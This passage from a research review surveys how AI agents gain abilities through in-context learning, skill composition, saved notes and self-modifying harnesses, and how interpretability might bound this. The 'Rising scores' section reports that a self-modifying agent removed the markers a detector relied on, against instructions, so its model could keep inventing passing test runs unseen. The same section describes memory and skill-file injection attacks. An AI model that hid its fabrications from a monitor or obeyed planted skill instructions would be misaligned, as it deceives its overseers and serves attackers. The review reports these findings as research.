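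Results since then have been mixed. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "no" when a set of directions led back to the starting point and "yes" when they did not. The model did very badly with examples alone and much better after training on them. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model could learn swapped labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a personality. However, every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), including some with little more than a billion weights, learned swapped labels on tasks that tested understanding of a given text.

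In the swapped-label test, the model has to learn a new rule and also suppress an old habit, so a failure may only mean that the habit is strong. Tests with invented rules avoid this problem. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), every prompt has its own made-up grammar, with word stems drawn from 7,128 possibilities and endings from a list of 30. The stem in the question never appears in the examples, so the model can't answer by remembering a pairing.

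Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave models written descriptions of fictional languages with no examples. They chose rules that went against common patterns in ordinary text, so that familiar word sequences would often lead to the wrong answer. They collected 50 outputs for each combination of rule and model, from GPT-4o, Qwen (with and without extended reasoning), OLMo and Llama. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it. Most models followed most rules, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied a lot between models, and none of these models is among the strongest available now.

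Languages with very little written material offer a more natural test. Researchers gave models a grammar book for one such language, Kalamang, and asked them to translate English into it. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that an early system scored 45.8 on a measure of overlap with correct translations. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, scored 59.1, higher than a person did.

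A 2025 study found that models learning a language from a book got most of their help from its translated sentences and made little use of its grammar explanations, so this kind of learning is less clear evidence of task learning than it sounds. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), which cites that finding, describes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to make better use of grammars and dictionaries for languages it has not seen. If a system's weights and context can both change, training could therefore increase how much it learns from everything it reads afterwards.

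Early in 2026, even leading models often failed to use unfamiliar material. *CL-bench* (2026) tested them on realistic tasks and supplied documents containing all the new knowledge they needed. The most common reason they failed was that they ignored something in the documents. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence that models can work out rules for themselves. If the games were really new, the model could not have recognised them from training, though it already had the basic knowledge the designers had built them on.

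### Known parts in a new combination

The ability to write the converter for the old laboratory instrument is hard to describe as either latent or learned from outside. The agent could already write programs but did not know the format, and the page of known readings contained no program. It needed both its programming skill and the readings to produce a working converter.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied how a model learns to combine functions, using invented ones that change strings of letters. They first taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions that it had never seen together, and could also solve problems that combined more than two. The skill carried over to a different kind of task if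 the model already knew the separate operations. Training the model to predict the same material as text did not have these effects.

Practice at combining skills seems important. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model only for applying single functions, and it became very good at them without learning to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on two separate skills after training but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero.

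*Composition-RL* (2026) chained maths problems together so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on chains of two led to higher accuracy on chains of three than ordinary reinforcement learning did, at 69% compared with 40% for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78% compared with 58% for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that the structure of the combination also matters. Models that practised building arithmetic expressions from given numbers could use arrangements they had not seen in training, but they mastered evenly balanced ones earlier and kept struggling with some lopsided ones.

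Other evidence suggests that improving a model's individual skills can be enough for it to solve problems that combine them. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single steps in four invented kinds of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a base model had failed on all 128 tries, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The results probably differ from OMEGA's because a written expression shows which steps to take and in what order, whereas in OMEGA the model had to work out that it needed both skills.

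The paper explains the sudden improvement with a multiplication. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability

0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

Training that raises the success rate on each of five steps to 70% raises the chance of completing all five to 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, because the untrained model would usually fail all 128 tries. But that classification depends on the number of tries allowed. With 2,048 tries, the untrained model would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, so the same ability would count as latent.

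### An experiment that could tell them apart

The closest existing experiment is in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026). Before any reinforcement learning, Qu measured whether small models could solve a whole problem within 64 tries and whether they could carry out each part separately. The two parts were moving the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and adding three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Each full problem required both parts, in a sequence of two to four steps. The table gives success with one try, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

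| What the model had practised beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both parts, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both parts, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| Both parts, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

Models that could do only one of the two parts learned nothing. Qwen also learned nothing when it could do both parts perfectly but never produced a full solution. A hundred examples that combined both parts gave it a few successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

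Gemma's result in the second row shows that tests done before training can mislead. Gemma had failed all 9,600 tries on the test problems, yet after training its average success rate was 48%. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and these few successes were evidently enough for it to learn from. Tests of separate parts could also mislead. Some models that had never practised adding three by itself scored about zero on it, but did it correctly inside longer solutions.

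Both parts in Qu's experiment were in the model's weights. To study an agent that learns from documents, testers could extend the design as follows:

1. Invent a task after the model's training data ends, and write material that supplies something the model lacks.
2. Give a fresh copy the task without the material, with thousands of tries and generous limits on time and length.
3. Give a much weaker model the material and ask it to do the task.
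4. Let the agent learn from the material, and let another copy learn from the same amount of irrelevant material.

If the fresh copy sometimes succeeds without the material, the ability was latent at that budget. If it always fails but the weaker model succeeds by following the material, the ability came from the material. If both fail and only the agent with the useful material succeeds, the ability came from combining what the model already knew with the material. The copy with irrelevant material shows how much practice alone contributes. If the agent learns by trial and error, testers can treat the record of its attempts and error messages as the material.

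The weaker model has to be able to read and follow instructions, or testers can't conclude anything from its failure. Testers would probably need several weaker models of different strengths, and the answer would sometimes be a matter of degree.

Each result would call for a different precaution. More tries and better prompts can reveal a latent ability before release. Limiting what an agent can read may delay an ability that depends on outside instructions. Combinations are harder because testers have to guess which ones matter. A hundred separate skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, before counting outside documents. Testing the parts would narrow the search, but Qu has not yet shown that such tests improve predictions beyond what repeated tries at the whole task already provide.

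## How far gains from memory, tools and self-modification accumulate

An agent that learns for months can build on an ability, whether that ability was latent or new. How good the agent becomes depends on whether its gains continue or run out. Suppose an agent starts out failing every task in a set and then learns in rounds. The table shows the share of tasks it still fails under three patterns of learning.

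| Pattern of learning | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each round removes 10% of the remaining failures, but learning stalls after round 5 | 59% | 59% |
| Each round removes 10% of the remaining failures | 59% | 12% |
| The first round removes 10%, and each later round removes a share one-tenth larger than the last | 52% | 0.07% |

The first two patterns are identical for five rounds. If testers know that learning has stalled, they can estimate the highest score roughly by adding a small margin to the score they have seen, but if it hasn't stalled, that estimate will be far too low. The third pattern, in which the agent also gets better at learning, would also be hard to spot early, because on a test with 50 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about 7 points, which is as large as the gap between this pattern and the other two after five rounds.

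A flattening score is also weak evidence that improvement has stalled. In the second pattern, the agent fixes the same share of its remaining failures each round, but the first round adds 10 points to the score and the twentieth adds only 1.4.

### Notes and saved skills

Agents that save skills work in a loop. The agent attempts a task, something checks the result, and the agent or another program writes down what worked. The agent then reuses it when a similar task comes up. The agent that wrote a converter for instrument files completed this loop once.

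An early example was Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. It kept a library of programs that had worked and revised them after seeing the results of running them. A later method, ACE, divides the work between a generator, which attempts tasks, a reflector, which draws lessons, and a curator, which adds the lessons to a playbook. The curator makes small edits because rewriting the whole playbook can lose details. ACE did poorly on Continual Learning Bench, but its division of labour has influenced newer systems.

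In November, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026, *Learning by Doing*) tested one of these, a commercial service from Zep. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted every task. The service turned the attempts that passed an outside check into written skills, which the researchers then froze. Three weaker models attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at several levels of reasoning effort. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

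Most of the gain came from tasks that Opus, the teacher, had solved. In a test of customer service at a bank, the weaker models gained 17.0 points on the tasks that Opus passed in all four tries, but only 0.6 points on those it never passed. Opus's ability was therefore an approximate limit on theirs. One model did exceed that limit on a test of office work under written policies. With skills, it passed up to 58.3% of tasks, compared with 52.8% for a single run by Opus.

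The skills also caused some failures. In each comparison on the 625-task office test, they let the model pass 73 to 94 tasks that it usually failed without them, but made it fail 14 to 32 that it usually passed. In another test, two versions of a task needed different rules. One asked for items the user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for items "liked or downloaded", but the saved skill kept only one rule.

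Chalef and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen3-8B, learn from its own successes at household tasks in a text game. Its success rate in rooms it had not practised in rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. When its prompt already included a worked example of the same kind of task, the rise was smaller, from 74.6% to 82.8%. In all these experiments the service compiled the skills only once, so the results don't show whether later rounds would add as much.

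A more capable model may get more out of its notes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that giving Claude Fable 5 persistent files improved its play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it did Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable also reached the game's final act three times as often. These ratios do not show how large either gain was or whether it was still growing. A developer who used Opus 4.8's gain to predict Fable's would have allowed for too little improvement.

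### Faster research, similar results

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether agents carry useful lessons from one machine-learning project to the next. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related projects, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, allowing half an hour per project. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from project to project, while another started each project afresh. The weights stayed fixed, and neither copy saw the hidden test scores.

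| Agent | Gain in average best score during the project | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The middle column shows the best score so far, averaged over the half hour, so a copy that finds a good solution early gets a higher average. If one copy reaches 80 points after 5 minutes and the other after 20, their averages are about 67 and 27, although both finish with 80.

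For most agents, experience helped them reach good results sooner but did not make better results possible. A quarter of the way through a project, experienced copies led fresh ones by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The experienced copies mainly reached a first working solution sooner, and sometimes that solution was also better. After Qin and colleagues corrected for both advantages, no experienced copy improved faster than its fresh counterpart.

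Three of the sequences used artificial data and had five projects each. In these, the head start was usually larger on later projects than on the first, so gains in speed may still have been accumulating when the sequences ended. But most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. Within both the Claude and GPT families, the stronger model gained less in final score than the weaker one, the opposite of Anthropic's result with Fable. Stronger models may have had less room to improve on these projects.

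Experience sometimes hurt performance. In a separate experiment, very specific written notes kept Sonnet using a weaker kind of forecasting model. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, notes from unrelated projects improved final results about as much as relevant ones did, which suggests that some of the benefit did not come from the lessons in the notes.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own tools

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent change its own harness over 80 rounds. The system replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming tasks, and it works as follows:

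1. The archive starts with one agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a simple tool for viewing files and overwriting them.
2. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines a log of one of its failures and proposes a general improvement.
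4. It writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
5. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and then on more if it does well.
6. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

One agent changed the tool that overwrote whole files to one that could replace an exact piece of text, and many later versions built on this change. Other agents learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

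The best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, compared with 20% for the original. Both agents used the same model, so the result compares that model with and without the tools and working methods it had written for itself. The experiment does not separate the effects of the tools and the methods. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

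Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the process removed.

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 33% |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 33% |

The first two rows are evidence of some compounding, because agents that had already improved made better changes. When the original agent made every change, gains tapered off quickly. The last column shows that self-modification left about half of the new agents unable to edit code, even in the full system. The archive kept these failures from ending the run and let the system continue from agents that scored worse than their parents but later led to better ones.

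Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have brought further gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its final score was close to the 51% that OpenHands, a harness people built around the same model, achieved on the same 200 tasks. The run may therefore have reached roughly the performance that engineers could already achieve with that model.

Some of the gains carried over to other models and tests.

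| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

In the original harness, the newer Claude 3.7 looked no better than Claude 3.5. In the evolved harness, Claude 3.7 solved 59.5% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 solved 50%. A developer who upgrades the model inside an agent with months of accumulated tools could therefore see a jump in performance that tests in a basic harness would not predict. Such a jump is not certain, because a harness that evolved around o3-mini raised Claude 3.7's score by only about one point (last row).

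### Improving the way an agent improves itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agents could not change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. Each agent has one part that does tasks and another that proposes changes to the whole program, including its own code. The base model, the scoring and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

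After 80 rounds of coding, the new system had made gains similar to the original's. It did better on other work. After 100 rounds, its median accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper was 71%, compared with 63% for a system designed by people. It started at 0% only because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format.

The agents built some of their own learning aids, such as a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. These helped them recover from mistakes. In one run, a change made the agent recommend accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. The agent recorded in its notes that it had overcorrected, and it set stricter criteria in its next change.

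To test whether the ability to improve had itself improved, the researchers moved agents from paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to difficult maths problems. They froze the part that proposes changes and let it work for 50 rounds. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% with the experienced version of that part, but typically stayed at 0% with the original. Moving only the part that does tasks raised accuracy by 10 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the first step was again to fix the format of the answers.

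A longer experiment gave much less evidence of compounding. When both kinds of agent could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 64% and the fresh ones 61%, a difference that chance could explain. As in the research projects, the experienced agents started far ahead, but the fresh ones nearly caught up.

The experienced agents also scored 64% after 200 rounds, barely above the 63% that agents with frozen experience reached in 50. This looks like a plateau, but an experienced agent that started from a human-designed grader reached 70%. With so few test problems, the gap between 64% and 70% may be chance. If it is real, the plateau came from the search's starting point, and the model could have done better.

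Other successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases its changes on how several agents handled the same task, instead of on one agent's failure. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores whether agents can decide which changes to keep by inspecting the code, without test scores. If that worked, it would remove the need for test scores, which are one of the few fixed parts of these systems.

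### Better harnesses or just more attempts

Part of the gain from rewriting a harness may come from using more computation on each task. Suppose an agent solves a task on 20% of tries. If it rewrites its harness to make three tries and can recognise a success, it will solve the task about 49% of the time, even though it is no better at a single try. The Darwin Gödel Machine made changes of this kind, and its better agents generally cost more to run.

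*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a measured gain into three parts: overfitting to the practice tasks, extra computing at test time, and a remainder that sets an upper limit on any general improvement. In many settings, the first two parts explained much of the gain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should compare evolved harnesses with agents that get only the same extra computing and feedback. According to *Dalek* (2026), evolved harnesses have not consistently done better in such comparisons, and their gains have carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent.

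These results make some of the reported growth weaker evidence of learning, but a release decision must still account for gains from extra attempts, because an agent that has learned to try a dangerous task three times is more likely to succeed at it.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) gives a small example of how unreliable early curves can be. Two models revised harnesses for 10, 15 or 20 rounds. GLM-5.2's score on validation tasks climbed steeply between 10 and 15 rounds and then levelled off, while Qwen3.7-Max's rose steadily through round 20. Extrapolating from the first 15 rounds would have greatly overestimated GLM-5.2's later score, and even 20 rounds were too few to tell where Qwen3.7-Max would stop improving.

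### Does a fixed model set a ceiling?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a criterion for when self-improvement has to level off. If quality starts at V₀ and cannot exceed B, the gains from all rounds together satisfy

gain₁ + gain₂ + gain₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

so they must shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 20% and cannot exceed 50% can gain a full point per round for at most 30 rounds. Gains can continue at a steady rate only if B itself keeps rising, which requires the set of changes within the agent's reach to keep growing.

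Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent can enlarge this set by rewriting its harness, even if its weights never change. For example, an agent that writes a script to test one part of a program in isolation can then check repairs that it previously had no way to verify, and some of these may lead to further tools. An auditor who checked only whether the weights had changed would miss this growth.

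Fixed weights plausibly still impose a final ceiling on what an agent working alone can do, because the model can only build harnesses it is able to devise. But a frozen model with a memory can run any program that someone else puts in that memory, so the ceiling does not hold for an agent that can download code or copy skills from a stronger system.

The evidence on current agents is inconclusive. When an agent revised its repairs to 55 software faults over four rounds, the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, but the remaining faults were also harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code fell from one saved version to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers used AI, so the decline may have nothing to do with the model's limits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed but not run an experiment that would hold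 a model fixed, add one harness feature at a time, and count how many tasks the agent can solve within many tries.

Running more copies may not help much either. Thirty agents based on two models from the same family all failed on some of the same faults, and more than half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 faults. Choosing the best answer from such a group gets a good result sooner, but under the paper's assumptions, that result cannot be better than the best its strongest member could achieve alone.

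The quality of the base model can also determine whether repeated self-modification helps. *Dalek* describes an experiment with STOP, a program that improves other programs and then tries to improve its own code. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

Systems that change their weights could raise the limit on what they can do. In SEAL, from 2025, a language model generates the material for updates to its own weights. A later method, Retrospective Self-Distillation, trains a model on its own past runs over several rounds. It raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the household tasks by 13.7 points, from 62.9% to 76.6%. The written skills from Chalef and colleagues added between 8.2 and 32.6 points to the same model, depending on the worked example in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differed, but it gives no sign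 that training the weights currently improves a model more than giving it text does. Weight updates can also erase older knowledge. Self-distillation halved one model's score on facts that had not changed.

### Rising scores and unwanted changes

A score can rise while the ability it is supposed to measure does not. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to stop Claude from pretending to use tools. In long conversations, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results. To detect this, the researchers looked for special markers that the harness attached to real tool uses and that the model copied into invented ones.

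One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by filtering out invented tool use. Another got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could then go on inventing results undetected. The agents could not see the detector's code in these runs, and such cheating was more common when they could. A forecast based on the scores would have wrongly ranked the second agent above the first.

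The scores also do not show whether each new agent still refused dangerous requests, because the main experiments tested its ability to write and edit code but not its safety in this respect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but they warn that if the benchmark misses a problem, repeated self-modification could make it worse with each generation.

A system that accumulates skills can also accumulate an attacker's instructions. Chalef and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which someone who can only send ordinary requests gets an agent to write malicious entries into its own memory. Saved skills are a more direct route, because agents follow them as instructions. In one set of tests, attacks hidden in skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models. Other researchers examined 98,380 publicly shared skills and found 157 malicious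 ones.

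## What analysis of a system's internals can say about what it could learn

A learning curve shows how an agent has improved, but not why the improvement continues or stops. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, might find limits that learning curves do not show. They cannot read a list of future abilities from the weights, because the agent has too many possible histories to search and no general procedure can predict what every program will do. But if an agent's weights stay fixed, they contain its procedure for learning from whatever it reads. Researchers who understood that procedure might be able to show that the agent cannot learn certain things.

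### A layer that can only fit straight lines

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that one layer of a very small, simplified transformer can learn from examples in its context by gradient descent. This is the standard way to train neural networks, and it works by measuring the error and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces it. The layer computes the prediction that a separate, very simple model would make after one step of training on the examples, while the layer's own weights stay the same.

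The layer does this with attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. Each example supplies a key and a value, and the token that needs a prediction supplies a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. Ordinary transformers use a function called softmax to rescale the scores so that they add up to 1, but linear attention leaves out that step.

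Suppose the context holds N examples, each a number xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and the simple model predicts wx for any input x. Its error is the average of (wxᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2. One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with learning rate η, gives

w = (η/N) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)

so the prediction for a new input x is

wx = (η/N) × (y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x) + … + yₙ(xₙx))

where n = N. The second line is also the output of linear attention when the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the query is x, and the layer multiplies the total by η/N.

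With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.4, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. This matches the rule "double the number", so the layer predicts 6 for an input of 3. But the learning rate is part of the layer's weights, and it suits only inputs of about this size. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, w is 0.2 × (8 + 32) = 8, and the layer predicts 24 for an input of 3.

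The layer's design prevents the layer from ever learning to square a number, whatever examples it is given. From the examples (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4), it gets w = 0 and predicts 0 for every input. Other weights would not help, because as long as the layer attends only to the examples, its prediction is always some number times x.

Training leads to the same procedure. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, and both versions failed in the same way on inputs outside the training range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason by proving that, for a simple class of linear regression problems, a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one step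 of gradient descent.

### Why the limit weakens in larger models

Adding layers allows more steps of gradient descent. With the first pair of examples and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a quarter of the remaining error in w, so w reaches 0.5 after one step and about 1.89 after ten. Trained stacks of layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs between steps, which sped up learning. Von Oswald and colleagues could still describe the behaviour of a five-layer model with a modified form of gradient descent, but their simple correction for scale no longer made its weights match the hand-built ones.

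Nonlinear layers remove the restriction to straight lines. If an earlier part of the network turns x into x², the attention layer can fit a linear function of x² instead of x, and so learn to square numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this with sine waves. What the attention layer can learn then depends on which features the earlier layers can compute, and in a large language model those layers contain billions of weights.

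Repeated generation removes the limit on the number of steps. Each token a model writes goes back through all the layers, so a model with ten layers can take thousands of steps if it writes a long enough answer.

The prompt can even supply the learning procedure. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that one fixed transformer can imitate any network in a large class if the prompt encodes that network's weights. The same transformer works however many layers the imitated network has. *DeepThink* (2026) describes a related result in which a fixed model approximately runs any algorithm from a finite library if the prompt specifies which one. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) reports that a frozen transformer can also carry out procedures for generating new data in context.

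In such a model, the weights act as an interpreter for programs the model receives later, as in the proofs that language models can be universal computers. These are also mathematical constructions, and trained language models may use this flexibility only rarely. Von Oswald and colleagues expected gradient descent to explain only part of how real transformers learn from context.

### What context does inside a language model

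An early method for finding a task inside a language model was to extract a function vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal signals while it reads examples of the task, such as replacing words with their opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that adding this vector during an unrelated prompt often made the model do the task without any examples. Among the models tested, which had between 6 billion and 70 billion weights, the effect was strongest in the largest. Adding the vector at a late layer had almost no effect.

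The paper concludes that these vectors are references to functions. A function vector is like the name of a program, which is useless without the program itself, and the program is in the model's weights. The method is therefore better at revealing abilities a model already has than at predicting new ones.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on an arrangement of words it could not have known beforehand. They placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid, then gave the model a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model had to predict a word that could come next. They also tested two other Llama models and two Gemma models, the largest of which has 9 billion weights.

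As the list grew, the model's internal representations of the words took on the shape of the grid. To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the representations of words that were neighbours on the grid. The total reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Simply copying pairs of words from earlier in the list could not explain the improvement.

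Old meanings sometimes persisted. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled circle, the usual order remained the strongest pattern in the model's internal signals, and the new order appeared as a weaker one. The model still learned to follow the new order if the list was long enough.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) later used the same task and found that models often could not flexibly use the maps they had formed. An auditor who saw a neat grid inside a model might therefore credit the model with an ability it does not have.

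Internal patterns can also change meaning during a conversation. Researchers often look for a direction in a model's signals that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information on the "true" side at the start can be on the "false" side by the end, or vice versa. This happened mainly to information relevant to the conversation, while general facts mostly stayed where they were. Pushing a model's signals along such a direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A detector that works early in a conversation may therefore fail later, even though the model's weights have not changed.

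### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on one transformer block is the same as that of a particular change to its weights. A block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Let W be the MLP's first table of weights, a the attention layer's output without the context, and a + d its output with the context. In the simplest case, the change is

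ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

and it works because

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d)

so the rest of the block receives exactly what it would have received with the context present. The model never actually makes this change. It is a different calculation with the same result.

The change has rank one, which means that multiplying one column of numbers by one row produces the whole table. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but 8,000 are enough to specify the change. Each token and each block gets a different change, so the low rank does not cap how much a model can learn from its context. A small change can also have a large effect, as it did when training 13 numbers made a model much better at maths.

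Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. They also trained the MLP weights on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent, which reduced the error similarly and changed the weights in a similar direction. This comparison is better evidence of learning than the proof, because the equation holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model.

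Because the weight change depends on the token, an auditor cannot turn a month of notes into one exact weight change and study that instead of the notes. Dherin and colleagues found a single change that approximated the effect of a context on many queries, but only in a one-layer model trained on regression.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also broadens the proof, but its experiment uses a five-layer regression model, with language models left for later work. There is still little public evidence on whether describing context this way would help predict what a frontier model can learn.

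### Notes, activations and weights need different kinds of inspection

Notes and code are the easiest kind of learning to inspect, because a person can open the files. An engineer could read the converter for the laboratory instrument and work out which files it would convert correctly. The effect of a note such as "start with the header, as with the last instrument" is harder to predict, because it could save one model hours of work and mislead another. Even readable code can help some models much more than others, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved harnesses did.

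Researchers have to examine a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it runs, to see how a context has affected it. Developers increasingly want to do this for frontier models because the models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitoring activations for signs of misbehaviour and finding the causes of past incidents. This monitoring could catch an agent that is about to misuse something it has learned, but it is not designed to estimate what the agent could learn next.

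Learning stored in the weights is the hardest to inspect or undo. In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez says nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. To find out what an update did, researchers compare the model before and after it, a method they call model diffing. The comparison is useful only if they can understand the parts that changed.

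### Reading individual neurons

A neuron in an MLP produces a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the model's signals in proportion to that number. For years, most researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret individually, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

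Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. They used this to trace which neurons cause a given output. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known evidence for superposition had been misread. For example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars may simply detect pointed shapes.

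Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, about 90% of the resulting units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a technical follow-up in November. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will fire.

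Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both.

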